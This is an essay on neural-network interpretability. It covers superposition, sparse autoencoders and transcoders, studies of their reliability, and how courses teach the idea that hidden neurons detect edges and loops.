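Another cause is chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights give each feature a slightly stronger connection to some neuron. Penalties or noise that favour sparse activations can then concentrate each feature on that neuron, which may be the same one for two features. If 10 features are each assigned to one of 100 neurons at random, the chance that at least two share a neuron is about 37 per cent. This is a rough upper estimate, because some features that start out on the same neuron may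 separate later in training. Lecomte and colleagues showed the effect in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones.

In their 2024 review, Bereska and Gavves list redundancy as another possible explanation, in which a network spreads features over several neurons to withstand noise during training. They adopt superposition as a working hypothesis but treat it as one explanation among several.

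A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated things because the observer has not recognized the property they share. The neuron that helps the digit network separate an 8 from a 3 responds to 8s, 0s and 6s because it measures ink on the left. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 also puzzled the people who found them until they thought of the right description. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural description in words, so failing to find a common property does not prove that there is none.

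### Does superposition occur in trained networks?

Polysemantic neurons are common, and superposition, the mechanism in the toy model, would produce them. But Barez and colleagues say that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from superposition and how much from the other causes.

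Direct proof of superposition is hard to get. A researcher would have to recover more features than the layer has neurons, using a decoder that reads each feature accurately from the same activations. A long list of neurons with mixed meanings doesn't show how many features there are or how their directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders find many clean directions, but that isn't proof either. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The assumption that a feature is a single direction is also only partly right. Shi and colleagues cite language models in which some quantities vary along a curve, and others in which a concept takes up several dimensions.

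But the evidence for superposition goes beyond toy models. In InceptionV1, the car feature spreads from one neuron that responds only to cars to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A rotation of the axes would not obviously explain this, because the layer applies a ReLU to each neuron. ImageNet also has many more things to detect than a middle layer has neurons, and each photograph contains few of them. Features share neurons in the toy model under these same conditions. The conditions are also common in language, since a sentence touches on a tiny fraction of the subjects a model can represent.

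The digit network doesn't meet these conditions so clearly. Its last hidden layer has 16 neurons, more than enough to give each of the ten digits its own direction. Its features are probably not sparse either. Sanderson's example of a 9 would activate at least half of the edge neurons in the first hidden layer, and a large share of digits have ink in a given region. In the table of arrangements above, sharing neurons is the worst choice when features are active half the time. These arguments only suggest what to expect, and a small network might still overlap some rarer features, such as the crossbar that some people put on a 7.

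Pearce, Baek, Yerrapati and their colleagues did not test for superposition in their studies of digit networks. In Yerrapati and colleagues' table of a 16-neuron layer, one neuron counted for both 0 and 1. Superposition could explain this, but so could rotated axes, a chance overlap or a broad template that no one has named. Showing superposition would require a decoder that recovers more than 16 separate features from the layer's 16 activations on ordinary handwritten digits.

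## If neurons are not the parts, can the real parts be recovered?

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neurons are a poor choice of parts for explaining a network because they respond to several kinds of feature. Attention heads, the units that move information between words in a transformer, have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse. If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis supposes, the obvious alternative is to search for those directions.

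### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for this search is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe one layer of another network. It holds a long list of directions, its dictionary, and tries to rewrite the layer's activations as a sum of only a few of them. The network under study does not change. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs in these steps:

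1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations x of the chosen layer at every token, meaning each word or piece of a word.
2. Give each item i in the dictionary an activation, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ). This step is the encoder. It works like an ordinary layer of neurons, but has many more of them than x has numbers.
3. Rebuild the activations by multiplying each item's direction dᵢ by its activation and adding up the results, plus a fixed offset: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … This step is the decoder.
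4. Calculate the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …), and adjust all the weights by gradient descent to lower it.

The squared error is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The rest of the loss is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active item and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

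The pentagon, with its five features in two neurons, shows why this penalty favours features over neurons. When only feature 2 is active, at full strength, the two neurons hold 0.37 and 1.14. A dictionary that listed the two neurons would need both items, for a penalty of about 1.5λ. A dictionary with an item along feature 2's own direction would need only that item, at a strength of 1.20, for a penalty of 1.2λ. No dictionary could give an exact reconstruction with a lower penalty, because the lengths of the pieces must add up to at least the length of the whole. The autoencoder is not given the five features, but as long as they are rarely active together, a dictionary with one item for each has the lowest penalty.

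The penalty also makes activations too small. For a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Many later designs control the number of active items in other ways. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations for each input, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each item.

Researchers usually call the dictionary's items "features", which assumes that they are the network's real parts. But a direction that is useful for reconstruction may not be one that the original network uses. Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers rely on indirect tests.

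| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures, from 0 (no better than always guessing the average) to 1 (perfect) |
| Automated interpretability | How well a short description, written by a language model, predicts when an item is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one item or a few can detect a known property of the text, such as its sentiment |
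| Causal editing | Whether changing some items changes one thing about the model's answer and leaves the rest alone |

### Thirty-four million items from one layer

Eight months after reporting readable items from a one-layer transformer, Templeton's team at Anthropic tested whether the method would work on a large language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use. They trained dictionaries of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected abstract features. Many items were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

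| Items in the dictionary | Dead items (per cent) | Live items (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4,194,304 | 35 | 2.7 |
| 33,554,432 | 65 | 11.7 |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live items. On average, fewer than 300 items were active per token, which is less than 0.001 per cent of the largest dictionary. The reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so it may miss up to 35 per cent.

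One item responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to neuroscience, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Many respond to the same idea in several languages, and some respond to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other items respond to sarcasm and to errors in code, which are much more abstract than edges or loops.

Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the concept they used to describe an item is reliably present when the item is active, and that changing the item's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages from 0, where the concept is irrelevant to the whole passage, to 3, where it cleanly matches the highlighted words. They had picked the four items above because they were easy to describe, so the results for these four don't carry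 over to a typical item. To test the second claim, they changed activations and found that the model's output shifted in line with their descriptions.

Some of the features concern deception and power-seeking. Templeton's team warn against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without telling lies. They also say that the set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model computes.

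### Three descriptions of the same curve detectors

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 offer a better check, because researchers had studied them closely before anyone trained an autoencoder on them. Researchers originally described ten of these neurons in the fifth layer, each detecting curves at a different orientation, with two large gaps in the range of orientations covered.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Some items in the fifth layer closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the neurons cover. A neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three items, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the item for both was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the strongest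 activation of the item for both fell, while those of the two single-orientation items grew. Another neuron, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, split into an item for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

Gorton calls this a very early report and offers it as a set of examples. The autoencoder's input also affected what it could find. The fifth layer has several groups of filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first used only the group containing the curve neurons, assuming that a feature would stay within one group. In later runs on the whole layer, many features spread across groups, though the curve features were among the most concentrated.

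*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that both accounts break a single object into fragments. A curve's orientation is an angle, so turning the curve through 360 degrees brings it back to where it started. If the layer's activations change smoothly as the curve turns, they trace a closed loop. An autoencoder with one direction per item has to cut the loop into slices.

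The simplest loop, a circle in a plane, shows the effect. Suppose the items are evenly spaced around the circle and only one may be active at a time. An item can rebuild only the part of the activation that lies along its own direction, so the error is largest midway between two items.

| Items on the circle | Angle to the nearest item at worst | Share of the squared length missed at worst |
|---|---|---|
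| 4 | 45° | 50 per cent |
| 8 | 22.5° | 15 per cent |
| 16 | 11.25° | 4 per cent |
| 32 | 5.6° | 1 per cent |

A larger dictionary can always cut finer slices, and nothing about the circle determines how many there should be or where they should begin.

Fel's team groups directions into blocks instead. A block is active if the combined length of its coordinates is among the largest, and its coordinates can then take any values. For a curve, the length shows whether it is present, and the position within the block shows which way it faces. The team tested this on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes. Blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape on average, compared with about 53 per cent for the items of a TopK autoencoder.

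On InceptionV1, one block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. The block had 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. Its response can be split into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn of the curve, and the first three waves account for 89 per cent of the variance.

| Repeats per full turn | Share of variance (per cent) | Orientations at which a single direction peaks |
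|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | One |
| 2 | 18 | Two, 180 degrees apart |
| 3 | 12 | Three, 120 degrees apart |

Fel and colleagues use the second wave to explain why some curve neurons respond similarly to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. Gorton's double-curve item might have a similar origin, though its two orientations need not be exactly opposite.

Grouping numbers into blocks can also shorten the description of the activations. If eight of 1,024 numbers are active, identifying which ones takes about 65 bits, but if they fill two of 256 four-number blocks, identifying the blocks takes about 15. On DINOv3, a newer image model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

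Fel's team call the many separate curve items an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the autoencoder's items, whose number depends on the size of the dictionary, but less so for the neurons. The network applies a separate ReLU to each neuron, and later layers take their input from those neurons through weights, as the hand-built curve circuit showed. The loop describes how the activations are arranged, but an account of how the network computes them still needs the neurons.

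### Would a second run find the same parts?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained on the same activations with the same settings often find different features when only their random starting weights differ. If their dictionaries contained the network's real features, they should match. Two dictionaries of 131,000 items for one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, had only 30 per cent of their items in common. The same thing happened in three models and with several autoencoder designs, though autoencoders with the sparsity penalty described above agreed more often than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

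How much two dictionaries agree depends on what counts as the same item. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a strict rule that pairs the items of two dictionaries one to one and requires both the encoder and the decoder directions to have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared only decoder directions, with the same cut-off. They trained 96 autoencoders of 16,384 items on a layer of GPT-2, and an average item reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Their model and dictionaries were also much smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, so the looser rule may explain only part of the gap.

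The average combines many items that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable items, those that reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the other runs, were active less often and responded more often to superficial features of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of their automatic descriptions but only 11.3 per cent of those for stable items. Removing unstable items also did little harm. Even when Gerasimov's team removed four times as many unstable items as stable ones, to allow for their rarer activity, the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions worsened much less.

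This partly defends sparse autoencoders, since the items that matter most are the ones that reappear. The unstable items may not be pure noise either, because a group of features can occupy a region of several dimensions that has no natural axes. Any ten perpendicular directions in a ten-dimensional region are enough to describe it, so two dictionaries could use different directions and still cover exactly the same region. If one set were a random rotation of the other, the best match for any original direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 on average, and a researcher would count almost all ten as different.

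Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The regions covered by the unstable items were similar across runs, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did about as well on another. But by their measure these regions take up 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's dimensions. Two regions that large would overlap substantially even if they were largely unrelated, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that stable items matter.

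Instead of rerunning the method to look for disagreement, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible explanations of networks small enough to examine completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, two of which appear in this table.

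| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 when only the first is true. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and output 1 when either is true. Both methods give the same answers, so a researcher has to look at the intermediate steps inside the network to tell them apart.

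A standard way to test what neurons represent is to swap their activations. If certain neurons hold the value of "A and B", replacing their activations for the input (0, 1) with their activations for (1, 1) should change the network's answer from 1 to 0. Méloux's team tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network and, for both, found neurons in several places that passed such tests perfectly. Many subsets of the network also computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had more than one valid interpretation.

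The networks are tiny, and a larger one might allow fewer explanations or many more. But researchers apply the same tests that failed to separate these explanations to large models, where nobody can list the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control the network. An explanation meant to show how the network really works needs stricter criteria. Explanations in terms of neurons have the same problem, so returning to neurons wouldn't solve it.

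### Scores that random parts can also reach

A test of a dictionary is informative only if a bad dictionary fails it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network receives real text, and its activations may still depend on which word came in. An item can then respond selectively to one word although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract items are, since a trained model should contain more than word detectors.

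In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used synthetic data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of items and the correct sparsity. When every feature was equally common, three of the four explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of those three found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth, the TopK autoencoder, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

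The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failed because of how they were trained. But when the features varied widely in frequency, as they seem to in real models, TopK recovered only 43 per cent of them and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, and nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

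The team then used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and replaced parts of the autoencoder with random values. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could change, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or more. The table gives the scores that Korznikov and colleagues report.

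| Test | Trained autoencoder | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have one of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov's team observed that ordinary autoencoders also keep their directions near the starting point, and suspect lazy training, as in very wide networks. If so, the directions of many items in an ordinary dictionary depend heavily on their random starting points, which would also help explain why two runs disagree.

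These results show that the four scores can't verify what sparse autoencoders find, not that the autoencoders find nothing. Claims that rest on a high average interpretability score therefore deserve less weight. The Golden Gate Bridge item has better support because it responds to images that the autoencoder never trained on, and a word detector would not.

Practical comparisons have also been disappointing. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that the autoencoders did no better than logistic regression, a simple method that learns one weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. Logistic regression requires choosing the concept in advance, whereas an autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for. But when the concept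 is already known, the autoencoder seems to add little.

### Language-model circuits in single neurons

The case for dictionaries assumed that neurons in language models are too mixed to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. The block of neurons in each transformer layer expands the residual stream into a longer list of activations, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result. Earlier studies compared autoencoder items with the compressed output, where the neurons are already combined, whereas Arora's team used the activations before compression.

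They tested both on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the preference should reverse when "secretaries" becomes "secretary". They ranked neurons by estimated influence on this preference, kept the highest-ranked, set the rest to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference survived. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of compressed outputs. With a better method of estimating influence, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, a circuit as small as those made of autoencoder items.

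Their other main example is the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already found the same groups in a different model using a learned dictionary. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

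The experiments that changed activations are good evidence that these neurons affect the answer in the way their descriptions suggest. The tidy diagram depends more on human choice, because the researchers selected 23 neurons from 257 after excluding 12 others by hand. They say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder items that are neurons

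Shabalin and Piotrowski approached the same question by studying transcoders. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders use a large dictionary with few active items, but they predict a block of neurons' output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits because each dictionary item has a readable input direction and output direction.

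Neurons in recent models also have input and output directions. Each neuron multiplies two quantities, so its activation can be positive or negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the two cases as separate units. They looked for transcoder items whose input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron. These "neuron features" formed a distinct cluster in the 13 transcoders they examined. In late layers they were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for over half of all activations in many of the models.

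The two researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their starting weights. The table shows how many items had a close match in the other run, and how many of those were neuron features.

| Items in the transcoder | Items found in both runs | Of those, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of reproducible items. The largest dictionary contained about as many reproducible items as the original layer has neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Most of the other items stayed fairly close to their random starting directions during training.

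To see which items reflect the model's own computation, they compared the transcoder's slopes (how its output changes when its input changes slightly) with those of the original block. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. It was the same with only the neuron features, but about 0.05 with only the other items. So the neuron features account for nearly all the agreement, although even the full transcoder agrees poorly with the block it imitates.

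The claim that only neuron features are reproducible is too strong for the larger dictionaries. At 1 million items, more than half of the reproducible items were not neuron features. The researchers also saw many such items in JumpReLU transcoders and did not work out what they are.

### How much of the one-neuron picture comes back

The 2026 results make the neuron a reasonable place to start again. A neuron in a language model can have a describable role, and changing the neuron can alter the model's answer as the description predicts. This is closer to the layered story than most researchers expected after the discovery of polysemantic neurons.

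The assumption of one neuron for each feature still doesn't hold. Even in the Texas circuit, four neurons together represent "say a capital", and the choice between "have" and "has" takes around 200. Positive and negative activations of one neuron can also mean different things. The clean descriptions hold mainly for strong activations. In automated tests, a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to tell apart as a transcoder item's, but the neuron's score fell noticeably once the tests included weaker ones. The same difference had appeared when people judged units in image networks. Neuron features were also rare in the early layers of the language models, where the layered story puts its simplest detectors.

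Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. The best unit can then differ between features. A few neurons are a good description for the capital of Texas, while for the orientation of a curve, a loop through several dimensions describes the activations better than a list of separate detectors.

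Dictionaries are still better at fine distinctions. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder item was most active on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of 1,500 cases, while the best neuron was in almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder items that combine two to four neurons respond only to red. These combinations could be the features that superposition predicts, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself uses them as features.

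## Does the story help or mislead learners?

In 3Blue1Brown's second video, right after reporting that the trained network had not found edges or loops, Sanderson grants that viewers might wonder why he introduced the network that way. He answers that it is "not meant to be our end goal, but instead a starting point". It is old technology, of a kind researchers studied in the 1980s and 1990s, and he thinks learners have to understand it before they can follow the modern variants.

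The story had a narrower purpose, which Sanderson states near the start of 3Blue1Brown's first video. He hopes viewers will come away feeling that the network's structure has a reason. A beginner who sees two columns of 16 circles between the pixels and the answer needs some reason for them, and the story supplies one in a couple of minutes. For this network it is mostly the wrong reason. Nielsen's network classified digits about as well with a single hidden layer, so the digit network's accuracy owes little to having one layer for edges and another for loops. The reason fits InceptionV1 much better, but a beginner may never hear of that network.

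Sanderson's other argument, that a feel for the weights gives learners a place to start when a network surprises them, is stronger. Someone who has set an edge neuron's weights by hand knows why the negative weights matter and can read a weight image. Learners need the same skill to see that the story fails, since Sanderson refutes it by drawing weight images. He adds in 3Blue1Brown's first written lesson that looking into the weights is a good way to challenge one's assumptions.

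The failure also leads naturally to the next topic. After the correction, Sanderson asks viewers to pause and think about how they would change the system to pick up edges and patterns. The written lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, gives a strong hint by noting that nothing in the training procedure uses the fact that some pixels are adjacent. It also points out that the network can't transfer a pattern learned in one part of the grid to another. A learner who works on those two problems is close to inventing the convolutional network.

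### The correction comes one video later

Learners get these benefits only if they continue to the second video, where the correction begins 14 minutes in. The first video lasts 18 minutes 40 seconds and has about 22.5 million views. Anyone who stops there is left with the uncorrected story.

Readers of the written version have to wait longer for the correction, which comes in the third lesson. The second lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, repeats the hope with a diagram and ends by promising a look at the trained network. The first written lesson also leaves out the spoken warning that the network will fall short of a couple of hopes. It keeps the remark that whether the network works this way is another question, but says the network is simple enough for readers to understand "exactly what it's doing", which nobody has shown for the second hidden layer.

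People and machines tend to drop the hedges when they retell the story. BibiGPT, a website that generates video summaries, includes a question-and-answer section in its summary of 3Blue1Brown's first video. One answer says that a network has several layers because lower-level neurons capture lines and edges, which later layers combine into loops and curves. Sanderson presented this as a hope, but the summary presents it as fact. The site's summary of the second video does include the correction, but someone who reads only the first summary will miss it, as will someone who watches only the first video.

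A web demonstration from 2026 goes further than Sanderson did. It displays the weight images of 128 neurons in the first hidden layer while a fully connected network trains on handwritten digits. In the caption, the developer promises that blurry noise will sharpen into edges, curves and strokes, and that each neuron will learn to detect one specific visual feature. Users can read this while the display is still waiting for its next training update, so it can't describe what their run produced. A layer of 128 neurons might develop more local patterns than Sanderson's 16 did, especially with the right penalty. But users who have just read that strokes will appear are likely to think they see some.

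### What courses assign

Teachers who use the series decide whether their students hear the correction, often by choosing how many videos to assign. The teachers of CSE 163, a university computing course, assign only 3Blue1Brown's first video. They ask students to attend to, among other things, the intuition for why organising neurons in layers helps, which in that video is the layered story. They tell students to skim the sigmoid's formula and a passage about matrices, and add that students are welcome to watch the rest of the series but the course will focus only on the first video. The course page has no correction. A conscientious student would therefore finish the assignment with the layered story as the explanation of why layers help.

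Simon Fraser University's *Neural Nets* handles the same material differently. The course assigns all four of the original videos and supplies questions with answers. One question in its notes on the second video is what the first hidden layer appears to recognise. The answer given is "Nothing obvious", and the notes add that the layer doesn't seem to recognise edges or loops. A separate question sheet for 3Blue1Brown's first video never mentions the story, and its answer to why there are two hidden layers is that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

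The Wellesley College page for *Introduction to Neural Nets* marks the first 16 minutes 35 seconds of the second video as the core part. Students who stop there hear the correction and Sanderson's defence of the story, but miss him asking, a few seconds later, how they would change the network.

WestGrid, a Canadian research-computing organisation, is inconsistent even across its own lessons. *Video What are neural networks?* assigns all four videos, 64 minutes in total, while *Video Artificial neural networks* assigns only the first and advises students to watch past the acknowledgements so that they don't miss the ReLU. The ReLU matters in practice, but so does the correction, which comes in a later video that these students are not assigned.

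Some learners get the material second-hand. In OLLI at UNT's *can computers think handout*, for a lifelong-learning course at the University of North Texas, the teacher acknowledges borrowing liberally from the first four videos for the opening session and praises the series for making intuitive sense without sacrificing accuracy. Whether students hear the correction depends on which parts a teacher borrows.

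### AI safety and interpretability courses

Introductory courses on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, rely heavily on the series and mostly include the correction. BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses online, listed both videos as core resources in *Unit 0*, the opening unit of its 2023 course, and does the same in *Unit 1*, on AI and the years ahead. Another unit, on how AI systems work, lists the first video as optional. These lists give titles without comment, so students get the correction only because Sanderson included it.

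MIT's *Week 0*, the optional preparation for a reading group on AI alignment, assigns chapters 1 to 6 of the series, about two hours of video. The organisers call a solid understanding of the playlist "fully sufficient" for their two objectives, explaining roughly how training works and describing the basic architecture of a transformer. A student can meet both without knowing what a hidden neuron responds to.

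MIT's list and the Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) both exclude chapter 7, which revises the picture of neurons. The Brown organisers write that every chapter except that one is useful. According to *How might LLMs store facts*, Wang's notes on chapter 7, the chapter covers superposition and concludes that one block of a transformer encodes far more facts than it has neurons. Leaving it out is understandable in a refresher, but students in these two programmes learn that the digit network has no edge neurons without learning from the series that one neuron per feature is a doubtful assumption in general.

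Learners may find what the digit videos leave out in other material. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, on understanding AI, includes an introduction to mechanistic interpretability and an optional reading on monosemanticity, the property of responding to only one feature. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda also recommends 3Blue1Brown, but for linear algebra. He wants readers to understand a change of basis deeply and intuitively. That understanding is good preparation for seeing a neuron as one direction among many, and the digit videos do little to teach it.

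### A newcomer's account

In *WTH does a neural network even learn?*, Nityesh Agarwal describes how the story confused him. His confusion began before he saw Sanderson's videos, with Nielsen's account of hidden neurons that detect pieces of a 0. He noticed that Nielsen offered it only for the sake of argument. He thought this meant that the network might pick other pieces, but that each would still be "some kind of an edge or a line or some loopy structure", because he couldn't think of another way to recognise digits.

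The caveat did not work for Agarwal, who took it as a warning about the details and kept the false principle. Sanderson's remark that the network's real behaviour is "another question" could be read the same way. The story gives beginners only one idea of what a hidden neuron could do, and warning them that it may be wrong does not give them an alternative.

Agarwal came to doubt the story partly by counting the neurons it would need. A loop at the top suggests a 9 and one at the bottom a 6, so each position needs its own loop neuron, and differences in shape multiply the number. Yet networks with 20 to 30 hidden neurons read over 95 per cent of digits correctly. He was then relieved to find Sanderson's second video, and set out to check it. The video showed only seven weight images, so he adapted Nielsen's code, trained a network with 30 hidden neurons and drew the weights of all 30. For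 each digit, he picked out the neurons with the strongest positive and negative weights to its output. Two that counted in favour of a 0 seemed to have a positive boundary around a negative centre, as one would expect. Most of the others made no sense to him, and nothing in the images for an 8 looked like a loop.

He also shrank the hidden layer. With ten neurons the network still classified 9,343 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and with five it classified 8,665 correctly. Neither layer has enough neurons to give each edge or loop its own, so the experiment is an easy and persuasive way to show learners that the task doesn't require a separate neuron for each.

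In one last comparison, he both added regularisation and divided the random starting weights by the square root of the number of inputs, which makes them 28 times smaller for a neuron with 784 inputs. The weight images changed so much that he was shocked. This fits the explanation that starting noise hides part of what a neuron has learned, although he can't tell which of the two changes was responsible.

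Agarwal credits the analogy with improving his understanding. His essay is some evidence for Sanderson's defence, since the mismatch prompted him to run experiments. But two errors remain in the essay after the correction. He still concludes that networks build hierarchies of features "just like we do", although his own network had only one hidden layer. He also generalises his result to neural networks, saying that their features are nothing like the ones people would use, which is false of the curve and car neurons in InceptionV1. Sanderson had said only that "this one at least" doesn't find edges.

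This evidence comes from one enthusiastic learner who trained his own networks and wrote about it. It leaves out learners who lost interest after the first video, because they don't write essays about how they picture hidden neurons.

### What education research covers

No study seems to have tested what learners believe after hearing the layered story, or whether the correction changes their minds. The closest research covers other misconceptions or other lessons.

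*Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) is about students' misunderstandings of overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. It sorts the errors into mistaken ideas about overfitting itself, mistaken ideas about how to cure it, and programming mistakes that students confuse with it. The paper offers a conceptual framework with examples, so it can't show how common each belief is, and it is not about hidden neurons.

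*Using Scratch to Teach Undergraduate Students' Skills on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes classroom exercises for students aged 16 to 18 who have not yet studied derivatives. The students train a network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output on the logical functions AND and OR, and see the weights at each step. The network is small enough that they can follow every number and don't need to guess what the neurons detect. But a single neuron can compute AND or OR, so these exercises can't show why a network would need a hidden layer. XOR could, because no single neuron of the usual kind can compute it. A lesson built on XOR would take about as long as the edges story and give a true reason for layers, though a much less vivid one.

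Some researchers, not only beginners, hold the belief behind the story. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), an opinion paper addressed to researchers in explainable AI, lists among their misconceptions the idea that deep networks learn human concepts by accident, with edges in early layers and wheels in later ones. It traces the idea to an assumption that complex tasks can be solved only with the concepts people use, which is very close to the reasoning that misled Agarwal. The paper argues that people have shared concepts partly because they need to communicate and face many different tasks, whereas a network does not have these pressures. Its argument that dropout forces networks to spread information over many neurons is weaker, because dropout, which switches off random neurons, made individual neurons in an MNIST autoencoder easier to interpret. The paper does not measure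 how many researchers hold the belief.

The only evidence on the order of teaching is a distant analogy. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people and small networks learned a rule and its exceptions under three curricula. In both groups, accuracy on the rule fell somewhat when accuracy on the exceptions recovered. If teaching about neural networks works similarly, a late correction might make learners lose some of what was right in the story, as Agarwal's sweeping conclusion suggests. But a laboratory task with a rule and exceptions is very different from a video about digits.

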